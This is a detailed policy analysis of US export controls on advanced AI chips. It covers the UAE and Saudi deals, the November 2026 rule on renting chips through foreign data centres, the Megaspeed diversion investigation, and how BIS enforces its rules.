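The first deal to replace the general limits came in May 2025, the same week BIS dropped them. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE. The White House said the UAE had promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

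The centrepiece is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or very roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, the first stage could run about 140,000 H100s and the whole cluster about 700,000.

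Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE's national limit would have been the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with assurances. An approved operator could have built the first stage, but the full cluster is more than twice what a national approval would have allowed any one company to have there in 2027. An American company with a universal approval could have built it only if it owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s worldwide. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so the actual gap between the cluster and these limits is even larger.

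The first licences were much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has at least twice the H100's TPP, so each authorisation was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s. Microsoft, which had its own licences, said that month that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had permission to ship 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s by TPP.

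In July 2026 BIS largely replaced these individual licences with a list of approved buyers, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. These buyers can receive AI chips in any quantity without a licence if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. The approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

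The change was narrower than press reports suggested, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned in *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* that some commercial companies there might gain little in practice. An Emirati bank or oil company that wants its own H100s still needs a licence. So does MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, though BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

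BIS used the Diffusion Rule to keep these controls in place. It had moved the UAE into Group A:5, a group of America's closest partners, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the rule's worldwide licence requirement for the UAE, although it was enforcing it almost nowhere else.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The rule does not define whether becoming American means moving the headquarters, changing the owners or just registering a new parent company, which may leave the same managers and shareholders in place. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics had a more immediate worry that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing.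 In July the EAR did not generally cover such rentals, and BIS restricted large ones only in November.

BIS justified the UAE's favourable treatment by citing the country's own export controls, the BIS officer stationed there to watch for diversion, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's help in the recent American military operation against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the decision as a reward for that help. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, likewise linked it to the UAE's growing part in Washington's strategy towards Iran. The Diffusion Rule would have rewarded the UAE for meeting published security standards. The 2026 rule contains no such standards for the data centres that receive the chips, and it includes investment and military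 support among the reasons for access.

Country-by-country deals give the United States more freedom to bargain. They also make the terms harder for other governments to predict, since those governments can't look up what they would have to agree to for a given amount of access.

The number of chips that have arrived is hard to determine. Microsoft's 21,500 A100 equivalents were already in the country in 2025, but the July 2026 rule gives no quantities, and licence-free shipments produce no individual approvals to count. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still "expected to operate" that year. The war with Iran had raised doubts about building in the region at all, but Nvidia's plans there "have not changed", according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026). A month later, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock,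 2026) reported that the company's own troubles had become a further risk to projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are also large, but its legal position is weaker. Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced in May 2025 that it would start with 18,000 GB300s and buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The November 2025 authorisation covered 35,000 chips, nearly twice the first stage but only a small part of the five-year total.

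BIS's July 2026 rule did not help Saudi Arabia, which remained in Group D:4, the missile technology list that the UAE had just left. Humain therefore needs further licences to carry out its plans, and BIS can refuse each one or attach new conditions to it. The difference between the two countries also affects American companies. Microsoft can send H100s to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one to send them to Riyadh.

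## The 2026 rule on renting AI chips through foreign data centres

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a BIS licence for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, including Canada. The rule narrowed a gap that had usually let Chinese companies rent H100s they could not buy. Before it, a seller needed a BIS licence to supply a server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, because of where the parent was based, but generally nobody needed one if the subsidiary rented the same server from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

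BIS issued it as an *interim final rule*, meaning it takes effect at once but the agency can revise it after reading public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion concluding that selling computing power over a network fell outside the regulations. The customer sends a job to a distant machine and gets back a result, but doesn't receive the machine. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. It applied similar reasoning to software on American servers, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. Foreign customers could use it remotely without an export taking place, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

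By the end of 2025, Chinese companies were renting thousands of AI chips. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a commentary from a company that sells data-centre services, gives two examples. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent gained access to 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection, under contracts worth $1.2 billion.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

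In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks must identify theirs. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but renting would not have required a licence. The proposal also left a large gap, because a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them out was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

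The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with cloud companies partly through its control on model weights. If a customer trained a controlled model on rented machines and then exported it without a licence, the cloud company risked aiding a violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask customers training such models whether they planned to export them. BIS never enforced the control.

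The Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, would change the underlying law by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, when *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) described it as pending, and it was still not law in early December.

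Supporters of the bill had a legal reason for wanting it, because BIS regulates the movement of things, "and a remote login is not a shipment", as the technology site Gear Live put it. The November rule works around this problem by regulating the chip, although some news summaries describe it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to the listed companies. Export lawyers call this an *end-use control*, because the licence requirement depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The bill would let BIS regulate the remote access itself, without tying the requirement to a shipment or transfer.

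### How much computing power counts

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, applies when a data centre provides the listed companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th chip takes the data centre over the threshold. Newer chips reach it much sooner:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
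| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 201 |

The last two rows use Nvidia's ratings for dense operations on 4-bit numbers, which are about 9,000 and 15,000 trillion per second. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three full racks exceed the threshold.

The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer receive more than twice the new threshold of computing power every year without a licence. INF Tech's Indonesian rental was about seven times the threshold, if its Blackwell chips performed like B200s. Tencent's rental was about 45 times the threshold, and the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would be 2.7 times the threshold.

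However, TPP measures how fast chips are and not how long a customer keeps them, so a Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s all year and stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in roughly five months, compared with less than two months on DeepSeek's own cluster. The limit would therefore have slowed a project like V3 without preventing it, though developers at the frontier now use far larger clusters.

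BIS also counts *linked data centres* together. According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the control by placing 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. But it would need to connect the sites to train one model on all the chips, and that might make the sites linked data centres. Running a finished model is easier to divide among separate sites, because each site can answer different users.

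The control covers 3A090 chips (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 computers, and related products, software and technology. It does not cover a data centre whose chips are all below the 3A090 limits, no matter how many it rents to Chinese customers.

### Which customers and uses the rule covers

The rule uses the same headquarters test as the 2023 licence requirement for purchases, so it covers a Chinese group's Toronto subsidiary. The nationality of a company's engineers does not affect whether the rule covers the company.

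Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the test, because BIS also counts indirect access. The agency also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. That inquiry is broader than the headquarters test. A company with Chinese shareholders may have its headquarters in Singapore, for example, but a seller would still have good reason to ask who runs it and whom it serves.

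The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopper sees or the video that plays next. BIS judged that they do not pose the same security threat as other uses. The exemption could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run social media and online shopping services. Because the same H100s can rank videos or train a language model, a data-centre operator cannot tell from the customer's name whether the exemption applies. An operator that relies on it needs some way of knowing what the customer is running.

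BIS also removed the de minimis allowance, which resellers might have used to avoid the controls. Under section 744.24, an American-origin chip inside a foreign server remains controlled, regardless of the value of the server's other parts.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it will have no default answer when a Chinese company asks to rent a large cluster. It could approve the rental with conditions.

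### Data centres that already have their chips

BIS covered later changes of use as well as new purchases, because a control on new purchases alone would have left out every chip already in a foreign data centre. Suppose an operator in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s for local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats their new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

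Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". A data-centre company could then lose access to the next generation of chips while its competitors upgrade. It is less clear how the deadline works for customers who use the chips partly for recommender systems, and Morrison Foerster identified this overlap as a matter for operators to examine.

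Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a shorter grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives 21 December as the deadline for completing them.

### A Canadian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

A hypothetical Canadian-owned company has 3,000 H100s in Quebec, which it needed no licence to buy. In December 2026, a Toronto software company asks to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model. The Toronto company is incorporated in Ontario, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

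The operator first works out the size of the contract:

1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP

This is over the threshold. The customer meets the headquarters test through its parent, and a language model is not a recommender system. The operator bought the chips for other customers, so the new contract is a change of use. It needs a licence from BIS before it begins, even though both companies and the chips are in Canada.

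If the customer asked for 700 H100s, the total would be 11.1 million TPP and the operator would need no licence under this control. Later growth could take it over the threshold, though. Another 60 H100s for the same customer at a linked site in Ontario would bring the total to just over 12 million, and replacing the original 700 with B200s would bring it to about 25 million. A prudent operator would also add together what it supplies to all its Chinese-owned customers, since the threshold refers to an aggregate.

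The rules are much stricter for buying chips than for renting them. The rental rule lets the Toronto company use 757 H100s, but a seller would need a licence to sell it even one, because the 2023 headquarters test for purchases has no such threshold.

A licensed contract for 1,000 chips could also complicate the operator's next purchase. If it orders 500 more H100s from a server maker in Taiwan, all for Canadian hospitals, the seller might need a licence as well. Read literally, the control applies to chips going into any data centre that provides the listed companies with more than the threshold, regardless of who will use those chips. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

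The Toronto company may have a simpler option in the United States. The EAR's controls on exports and transfers abroad do not cover a chip that an American seller delivers to a data centre in Seattle. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If renting from an American-owned data centre in the United States is equally unrestricted, the rule disadvantages Canadian operators competing for the same customer. It would also keep the chips where American authorities can most easily inspect them or switch them off, which may be part of the appeal.

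### The five-country licence requirement

Under the second main part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They need one whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, and the 12,000,000 threshold does not apply. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

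Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded from the destination licence requirement, as are foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. Amazon can therefore receive H100s at its own data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor, or a Canadian company that wants to build there, needs one. The seller has to report shipments made under the exclusion, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion covers only the destination licence, so the end-use control would still apply if Amazon's Malaysian data centre rented more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

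BIS has a reasonable argument for the distinction, since it can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a small foreign buyer. But where a company is headquartered is a rough measure of its trustworthiness. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in fast-growing markets over local firms and companies from allied countries, whatever their security measures.

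A free trade agreement did not protect Singapore from inclusion. The rule is also unusually open about using trade pressure to get help from other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider several responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips sent there
- a lower status in the American export control system
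- placing foreign companies or individuals involved on the Entity List, which restricts what sellers may send them, or temporarily prohibiting exports to them

The first of these could raise barriers in the American market to goods unrelated to computing, such as furniture or car parts, from a country whose government failed to stop illegal chip rentals. BIS has promised only to consider such measures and has not said it will apply them to any particular country. The threat still extends to allies, because the end-use control applies worldwide. If Canadian data centres became a popular way around the rule, Canada would risk both its exports and its favourable place in BIS's country groups.

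### Who wrote the rule

In its press release announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said that the text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and that it had issued the rule at their direction. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

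Commerce had been working on a remote access rule for some time. On about 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly finished, citing two people familiar with the process. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The scandal put pressure on the administration to act. By 4 December, Huang was back in charge of Nvidia, according to Nanos and colleagues.

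The disclaimer could mean that BIS did not want responsibility for the rule, or that the White House wanted credit for it. Either way, it has practical consequences. BIS has to answer questions about what "linked" means, process the applications before February and decide which rentals to approve. If BIS officials interpret the rule more leniently than the people who wrote it intended, those people are well placed to intervene.

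### The dispute over past rentals

The rule addresses past rentals more fully than many operators expected. Morrison Foerster wrote that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong initial argument. In Wiley's reading, American export controls before November 2026 did not bar a data centre from giving remote access to places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. A company that built its business on those opinions could fairly complain if BIS now treated it as having broken the law. Congress also spent 2026 considering a bill to give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted BIS already had it.

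The opinions, however, covered only the service of providing computing power, so exporting the chips could still be unlawful. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" companies headquartered in China. If an operator ordered 15,000 chips under a contract with one Chinese customer, which then used them continuously for several years, BIS might argue that the chips were "for" that customer from the start and so needed a licence. The argument would be much weaker against an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for a general market and later found Chinese customers among its users.

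Under the EAR, a company can commit a violation by buying, financing or servicing an item that it knows was exported unlawfully. A bank that lent money against a cluster in Johor, or a company offered its chips second-hand, would therefore want to know whether the original shipment was lawful. The 90-day provision gives them little reassurance. It sets out how operators can continue existing services, but a licence to continue in 2027 would not excuse an unlawful shipment in 2025.

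### The first effects on the market

Chinese companies had begun to react before the rule appeared. Reuters reported on 12 November that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity overseas, and that other companies had approached data-centre operators. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) noted that Reuters relied on three unnamed people. Any company that signed a contract and began service before 19 November gained at most the 90-day grace period.

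Nvidia then warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, Morales reported. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells chip-industry data, has collected reports of a much broader retreat. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro, two large American server makers, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver machines already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

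These reactions go further than the rule requires. A Malaysian hospital can still receive H100s if BIS grants a licence, and an American cloud company doesn't need a licence for the destination. Suppliers may be pausing until they understand the new requirements, in which case many shipments should resume. They may also have decided that a small buyer in Southeast Asia isn't worth the legal risk, in which case the pause would last longer.

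SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Cloud contracts often run for several years, so this figure does not represent a year's lost sales, and delayed contracts may still go ahead. Nanos and colleagues give a separate figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, based on public trade statistics on servers. Many of those servers went directly into China, so the $11 billion measures hardware shipments rather than the cost of the rule.

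China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Is it better to let Chinese companies rent?

Supporters say the rule corrects an obvious inconsistency, because a ban on chip sales does little if developers can rent the chips and train the same models. BIS called the control a "logical extension" of its existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited "for years".

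Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) made the opposing case in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, arguing that the United States is better off if Chinese developers use chips outside China. They wrote four days before BIS released the rule, when they expected Congress to act. They pointed out that rentals bring profits to American companies and let the United States watch what Chinese developers do. Washington could also cut off access almost instantly, which it can't do with a chip in Shanghai. They added that American start-ups benefit from the models and research that Chinese developers publish, and that renting makes China at least slightly less inclined to use its own chips.

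The claim about cutting off access is the most persuasive of these, and the 90-day deadline illustrates it. If the same Chinese companies had owned their chips at home, BIS could have done nothing about them in November 2026. But ending a rental doesn't recover what the customer has already produced, so a developer that finishes training a model in October can download its weights and keep using them after losing the cluster.

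The argument that rentals let Washington monitor how chips are used is weaker when a foreign company owns the chips. An American cloud company can see who its customers are, and the government can demand its records, but a privately owned operator in Indonesia has no general duty to tell Washington what its tenants are doing. The new rule may provide some of the monitoring its critics want, because BIS could approve a large rental on condition that the operator reports on it. Much will depend on how many licences BIS grants, because if it refuses nearly all of them, the United States will lose both the revenue and the ability to see how the chips are used.

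AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the rule by training models at home and running them overseas. The threshold encourages this because inference is easier than training to divide among many small, unconnected data centres. The rule would also make Beijing's own import limits harder on Chinese companies. The Chinese government has been holding back H200s that BIS has already licensed, and until November companies could make up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad.

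## Chip diversion through Southeast Asia and how the rules are enforced

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware in under three years. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether some of it ended up in China. They had announced no charges by 1 December 2026. BIS put the company on its Entity List in November 2026, citing a risk of diversion without saying that any had occurred.

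The case is unusual for its size and the political scandal around it, but its central problem is common. Once a server has left the factory, the seller and BIS have few ways to find out where it is.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has owned it since November 2023. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons cited a New York Times figure of more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. Both figures are for total purchases, most or all of which may have been lawful.

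Critics accuse Megaspeed of moving chips into China, which would have required a licence, and, separately, of keeping chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and renting them to customers in China. The New York Times described the rentals in an October 2025 article that Cherney summarised for Reuters. Such rentals were generally outside the EAR until November 2026. Evidence that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's data centres is therefore not evidence of smuggling, and may suggest that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

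The public evidence for physical diversion is mostly circumstantial. Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator, describes a 2024 investor presentation in which Megaspeed said the largest cluster built by an Nvidia cloud partner was "in a specific area", without naming the area. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near Shanghai that involved restricted Nvidia chips. This is a good reason to investigate further, but a job advertisement can't establish where Megaspeed's chips are. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations.

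Ownership also matters, because the rules on purchases include a headquarters test. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded in 2025 that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated from outside China, had no Chinese shareholders and showed no signs of diversion. Former US officials told the New York Times that Megaspeed's Chinese connections should have ruled out the sales anyway.

Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and has cooperated with inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 the company announced an American law firm would conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the firm publishes serial numbers and locations that outsiders can check, the census could settle much of the argument about physical diversion.

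### The investigations in Washington and Singapore

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

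Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before it said publicly that its checks had found no diversion. The two are compatible, since a company can stop selling as a precaution, but the statement was more reassuring than Nvidia's conduct.

Accounts of what happened after June 2025 conflict, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects them. According to an unnamed Commerce official, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Other unnamed sources say that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Critics in Congress connect the pause to Nvidia's emails.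 But a criminal investigation often takes priority over an administrative one, so the order of events does not show that Nvidia caused the pause.

Singapore is conducting its own investigation into possible breaches of Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the authorities had questioned the former chief executive and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The investigation of the company continues. Singaporean officials have complained that they asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and received little.

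Singapore took a similar approach in early 2025, when it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the case began with an anonymous tip and that the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said it was not directly tied to US export controls. Lying to a supplier about who will receive a server can be a crime in Singapore, even though breaching the EAR is not automatically one.

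### What Congress asked for

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, as Cherney reported. Many more requests followed in November 2026, after newspapers reported that US officials suspected the former Megaspeed executive involved with Jensen Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying accusation "groundless".

Most of the November requests concerned what the administration knew and why it had not acted sooner:

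- On 4 November, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Huang to attend a closed briefing.
- On 11 November, Warren and Coons asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records and to brief Congress.
- On 12 November, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees asked Commerce to preserve records of Nvidia's licences, its contacts with the department and the 25 per cent tariff on chips bound for China. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), also says that Commerce approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses.
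- By 13 November, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had asked Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in public, as described in ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026).
- Two House Democrats gave Commerce until 1 December to hand over its communications with Nvidia about Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

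Senator Maria Cantwell went further, accusing Commerce of ignoring months of warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. Her letter of 16 November was released in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Cantwell is an opposition senator, but the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had also complained publicly that Commerce had not blacklisted the company.

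### Seller checks and inspections

Enforcement begins with the seller, who has to find out who the customer is and how it plans to use the chips. Nvidia often has little direct contact with the final user, because it supplies server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which may sell through distributors. In 2024 it asked both companies to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers they had bought. Nvidia has also recently formed an export control committee. A seller's checks work only if it is willing to lose very large orders, such as those from Megaspeed.

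BIS can then visit the buyer for an *end-use check*, in which officials go to the place where the goods should be and compare what they find with the export records. They need the host government's cooperation, and a successful check confirms the goods' location only on the day of the visit, so it is little evidence of where they will be months later.

The agency has few people for this work, with fewer than 600 employees in 2025 to cover every kind of export it controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that year that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026, which is about 5 per cent of what Megaspeed's affiliates spent on Nvidia hardware.

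Other governments can help make up for the shortage of inspectors. Malaysia, whose trade agreement with the United States covers export controls, has required companies since July 2025 to give 30 days' notice before sending American AI chips out of the country.

### The Entity List

BIS can add a company it distrusts to the Entity List without proving a crime. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides, and Commerce chairs it. The BIS rule that added Megaspeed, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), refers to a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion.

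BIS listed Megaspeed, Swiftdata, four affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Apex had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian affiliates. Sellers now need a licence to supply any of the seven with anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

The listing came late if the aim was to keep chips from Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and since 19 November most sellers have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The listing will make the chips Megaspeed already has harder to repair, and it is a warning to banks and suppliers not to deal with the company, but it doesn't recover those chips.

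BIS's procedures let a majority of the committee add a company to the list, so opposition from Commerce alone need not have prevented an earlier listing. It is unclear whether the other departments ever forced a vote. The delay was also part of a wider pause. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. The administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

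### Penalties and prosecutions

BIS can impose civil penalties itself, normally up to twice the value of the transaction for a serious violation. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally sending $126 million of machines to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the machines and more than BIS's annual budget.

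Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. Three-fifths of that total came from the Applied Materials case, which involved no AI chips. The Commerce and Justice departments cite an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties since the Biden administration, but one very large settlement can greatly change such a figure.

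Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The maximum sentence under the main export control statute is 20 years. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. Three recent cases differ in size and in how far they have gone:

- **A guilty plea in Texas.** In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling. Prosecutors said the scheme involved at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that he exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.
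- **The Supermicro charges.** In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Senators responded with a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asking Commerce to consider suspending licences for Nvidia's advanced chips to China and to intermediaries in the region.
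- **The 917 servers.** A Chinese national faces charges over the smuggling of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300.

Only the first of these has led to an admission of guilt. If the dummy-server allegation is true, it also weakens confidence in inspections, since an official who counts machines in a rack may not notice that they don't work.

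### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the listing does not automatically cover the subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 BIS changed this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a data-centre business if one listed company owned 30 per cent and another owned 25 per cent.

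The rule lasted about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as the US side of a trade bargain. China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

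The rule stayed suspended past 9 November 2026 because BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China announced the same day that it would suspend its own export restrictions on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treated the American extension as part of the truce.

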